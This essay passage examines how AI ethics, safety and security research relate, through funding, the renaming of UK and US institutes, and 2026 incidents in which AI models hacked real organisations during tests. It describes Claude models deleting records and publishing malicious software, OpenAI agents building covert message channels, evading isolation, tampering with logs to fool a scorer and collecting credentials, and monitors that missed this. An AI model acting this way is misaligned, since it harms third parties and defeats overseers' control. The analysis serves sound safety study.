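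Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how the boundary could harm security researchers. Two teams might run much the same experiments on existing models, but only one might present them as a step towards preventing a future catastrophe. If donors and conferences reward that presentation, the money goes to people who already believe in the catastrophe, whatever the quality of the experiments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want donors to stop expecting researchers to link their work to preventing a catastrophe, and laboratories to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

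Their advice to donors is sensible. Their claim that the broad definition would prevent the most harm is less convincing, because they compare the field as it is with an ideal one in which people choose each project by how much harm it would prevent. Nobody can estimate that reliably for both a biased hiring tool and a rogue superintelligence, so people in a field that covered both would still have to argue about priorities. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not be the top priority, but give little argument for this.

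### Do the fields compete for the same people?

Talk of extinction can draw researchers away from other work only if they could do either kind. Safety and ethics researchers seem to have fairly separate careers. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found almost as many on safety alone (2,874) as on ethics alone (2,959). More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5% of the papers provided over 85% of the links between the two. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used some of the vocabulary of both fields, so the split is not quite as sharp as it appears from the collaboration figures.

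The two sides also mostly ignore each other in research papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify how 3,555 papers dealt with the tension between the fields, and 95.4% did not engage with it. Only 32 tried to discredit the other side. The dispute is much more prominent in editorials and on social media than in research.

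Security researchers can move into work on extinction risk fairly easily, because someone who has spent years breaking image classifiers already has most of the skills needed to test whether a chatbot will help make a bioweapon. Carlini made roughly this move. His work could still be useful to a bank that uses AI, because he was still looking for ways to make models misbehave, and techniques that work on a frontier model often work on the bank's model too.

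### Who pays for what

More money for one cause means less for another only if the total is fixed. Suppose donors and governments spend $100 million on making AI safe and secure, and $40 million of it goes to security. If fear of extinction doubles the total but cuts security's share from 40% to 25%, security gets $50 million. Security researchers who complained would be right that their share had fallen, but they would have $10 million more than before.

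The clearest case of safety funding leaving out security is a US National Science Foundation programme that excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. Qi and colleagues, who describe the programme, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy helped fund, also note that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding such defences separately. The exclusion looks more like a division of labour than a decision that attacks did not matter, though it probably kept safety and security researchers apart.

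Open Philanthropy's other grants support the opposite claim, that fear of extinction has brought money into security research. In 2021 it paid for work on adversarial robustness at several universities. One recipient was David Wagner of Berkeley, who had worked with Carlini on breaking defences. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research and listed adversarial machine learning, including jailbreaks and backdoors, as the first topic. These were substantial sums for academics who study attacks on models, and they came from a donor whose main concern was catastrophe.

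It is harder to say what would have happened without that money. Companies that sell AI agents need to stop prompt injection whatever they think about extinction, because customers will not trust an agent that strangers can control. Governments also pay for security for its own sake. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws, offered $29.5 million in prizes with no reference to existential risk.

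Outside this small field, the effect in either direction must be slight. The research company Gartner estimated that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, more than 5,000 times what Open Philanthropy had offered. Hospitals and banks don't buy firewalls from the budgets that fund research on superintelligence, so donors who fear extinction can't have deprived ordinary cybersecurity of money, and they haven't funded much of it either.

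### The institutes change their names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, building on a government taskforce that had £100 million in funding, and the United States founded its own AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. Both were meant to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The two governments created them partly because of fear of extinction, so the institutes are useful evidence of how that fear affected governments.

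Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It approves of this shift for now, because resources are limited and other risks are more urgent. If talk of extinction had been crowding out attention to present harms, the shift gave that attention a chance to recover.

Three days after the summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, welcomed the new name and said that security had been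 the institute's focus from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the decision to leave out bias.

British ministers stopped talking about extinction and dropped bias as a concern within the same week, and the change benefited national security but not ethics. That is not what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. But this is only one case, and the government had other motives, including its relations with the new Trump administration.

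Research on loss of control continued in Britain after the institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

The American change went further. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the department's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples left out discrimination and loss of control, the concerns that people in the two camps had feared a national-security agenda would push aside.

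The centre continued to work on attacks against AI systems. That September it reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. The same month, OpenAI said the centre had found flaws in the ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using.

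## Is an AI that breaks into computers a security problem or an alignment problem?

It can be both. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers while their developers were testing how well they could hack. Most of them got out because someone had left a test system connected to the internet, which is a security failure. But some continued their attacks after encountering strong evidence that the targets were real, which is an alignment failure, since nobody wanted them to attack real organisations. Security and alignment concerns also overlapped that year in the protection of model weights and in the use of AI by criminals and defenders.

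### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, and Anthropic began checking its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. A search of about 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

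All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
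|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away as parts of the simulation |
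| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were and did what the exercise asked. Nobody had checked every route to the internet, the instructions set no limits on where to search, and nobody was watching the tests live. Claude got into the victims' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that these cases and OpenAI's were mainly about containment, and that the security fundamentals of the past thirty years still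 decided the outcome.

This reading is practical because a security engineer can disconnect a test system without knowing what the model inside it believes. But it explains the models' behaviour only if they made an honest mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew that part of its account, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

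### Was it an honest mistake?

The most worrying case was Mythos 5. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic tested this explanation by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but rarely did so when that would have interrupted its task.

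The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the only problem had been a false belief, the added evidence should have changed what the model did as well as what it wrote.

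But clear evidence did change what Mythos 5 did. When one line of the evidence stated outright that a system was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch also helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic describes this as momentum, and calls the two faults it found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

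These experiments have limits. The replays started partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing a pattern from earlier in that run, and Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. The September account is unflattering to Mythos 5, which makes it more credible than the July one, but it also supports Anthropic's public case for pacing AI development. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for its own investigation.

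Anthropic found no single cause, but it now regrets one decision, which it thinks probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. There were weak signs that this practice made the model lazy, and employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Alignment research had spread because it made models more useful, but here Anthropic had to choose between the version employees found more usable and the one trained to accept failure.

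In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfigured test can't explain those actions.

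### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service during a test. Irregular, which had run that test too, told Reuters that the cause was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). It also said the model had not escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

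In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in one of Irregular's tests, and had stopped once it identified the companies as real (Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). A Google vice president told reporters that the company had not disclosed this earlier because "the model acted appropriately" (Kerns (2026), *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google called it a case of "mistaken identity".

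That standard is generous, since Gemini stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped by itself, but Anthropic still said it had gone further than the company would want. So whether a break-in counts as misalignment depends partly on which company is judging.

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google share a tester and a mistake, so they are not three independent warnings about security. They were more like what Schneier calls a class break, in which one flaw exposes every system that shares it. They are more informative about alignment, because the mistake worked like an accidental experiment in which several models had the same opportunity to break in, and some stopped while others continued.

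OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running OpenAI's models, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to leave each other messages, got around the controls that kept them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message channel between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research.

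The agents were trying to pass a hacking test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly thought the scoring program would also check their method. They spent days on break-ins that could not have raised their scores. Greenblatt reports that they also tried to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, including by tampering with logs. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in 2021 about systems that exploit a scorer's errors in this way.

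OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. A hard task and no good way to give up were enough to produce it, without any desire for power.

Ordinary security practice failed as well. An OpenAI team saw signs of the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to a related incident in July did not realise what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but the agents built another within days. A better-informed response might have ended the affair in May. But a connection left open by mistake would not explain how the agents also got past a repaired system.

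### Protecting the weights

None of these models copied itself out of its developer's computers. A model that did would be much harder to stop, and a spy who stole a model would cause many of the same problems. People who fear loss of control and people who fear espionage therefore both want laboratories to guard their model weights.

They share the argument that a developer can't keep a model safe without keeping it secure. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and ignore any order to shut it down.

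RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sets out five levels of security. Each is a threat model that names the attacker a laboratory should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
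| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

Some defences work whoever the attacker is. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the laboratory's network limits outgoing data to a gigabyte a day, copying the weights out would take about 1,000 days, whether the sender was a spy, a bribed employee or the model itself.

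The security levels are better suited to spies than to rogue models. A model, like an insider, already has a place inside the laboratory's systems, and each generation is better at hacking, so a laboratory whose defences stayed at the same level would be less protected against its own models every year. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents did their damage without moving their weights.

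The two groups may also disagree about secrecy. Someone worried about spies wants as few people as possible to have access to a frontier model, while someone worried about loss of control may want outsiders such as METR to examine it.

Another objection is that guarding the weights only delays the spread of hacking abilities. Anyone can download open-weight models, and OpenAI expects these models to soon match the hacking abilities of its own. But even a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

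### Tools for attackers and defenders

Anthropic used that reasoning in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. According to the Associated Press, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Attackers and defenders can both use the same flaw, but a defender who finds it first can repair it for everyone.

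The restriction was a precaution against misuse. A later test of Mythos 5, which involved no customers, showed that the restriction offered no protection against misalignment.

Attackers did not wait for Mythos to start using AI. *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Google said in May it had disrupted a criminal group that was trying to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use.

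On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

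This supports Carlini's 2025 argument that language models are dangerous mainly because they make harmful work cheap. It is only partly reassuring, because many organisations don't follow good practice, and when attacks are cheap an attacker can try all of them. The agency could also describe only the attacks that somebody had noticed, and two of the organisations Claude broke into had noticed nothing.

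AI also helped defenders. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after repairing bugs in some of them. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4, this way. Unlike a test, which can show only that the attacks someone tried have failed, a proof covers every input within a stated range. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

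A proof covers only the properties someone specifies, though, so Claude would still have got in through weak passwords. The method also can't yet be applied to the models themselves, because nobody knows how to write "does not act recklessly" as a formal specification. In the terms of the Puerto Rico agenda, Claude has made verification much easier but has not made progress on the problem of validity.

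### Two sets of predictions

Sceptics see these cases as ordinary failures that ordinary practice would have prevented. Worried researchers see early forms of loss of control. Both can explain what has already happened, so the better test is what each leads one to expect:

| | If these were ordinary failures | If these were early forms of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| After laboratories isolate their tests properly | Break-ins become rare and stay minor | More capable models find new ways out |
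| As models improve | They judge their surroundings better and stop sooner | They become better at justifying or hiding harmful actions |
| When people use agents at work and at home | Standard safeguards catch nearly all serious failures | New situations produce failures that nobody tested for |

The sceptics have good evidence from the tests Irregular ran. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been offline, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three it studied closely. Better training also seems to help. In another set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

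The OpenAI case fits better as an alignment problem, because the agents got around their isolation and did so again after a repair. Anthropic's admission that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe also supports the alignment view. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning kept describing everything as simulated.

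None of this met the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s strict definition of loss of control, because the companies could still shut their models down. Anthropic also found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its task or tried to hide what it did. But people were not fully in control either. The Mythos 5 run ended because its session timed out, while the model was preparing a second piece of malicious software. Anthropic learned of the January break-in seven months after it happened.

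Anthropic and OpenAI both call their incidents "warning shots". The phrase implies that something worse will follow, which is the point in dispute. The sceptics' explanation is also incomplete, because several of the world's best-funded AI companies and a contractor that specialises in AI security all failed to follow the ordinary practice that would have prevented these break-ins. That practice is also harder to apply outside a laboratory. A company can disconnect a test from the internet, but people want a personal agent so that it can use their email and accounts. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks that if such agents began passing messages as OpenAI's did, they would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next.
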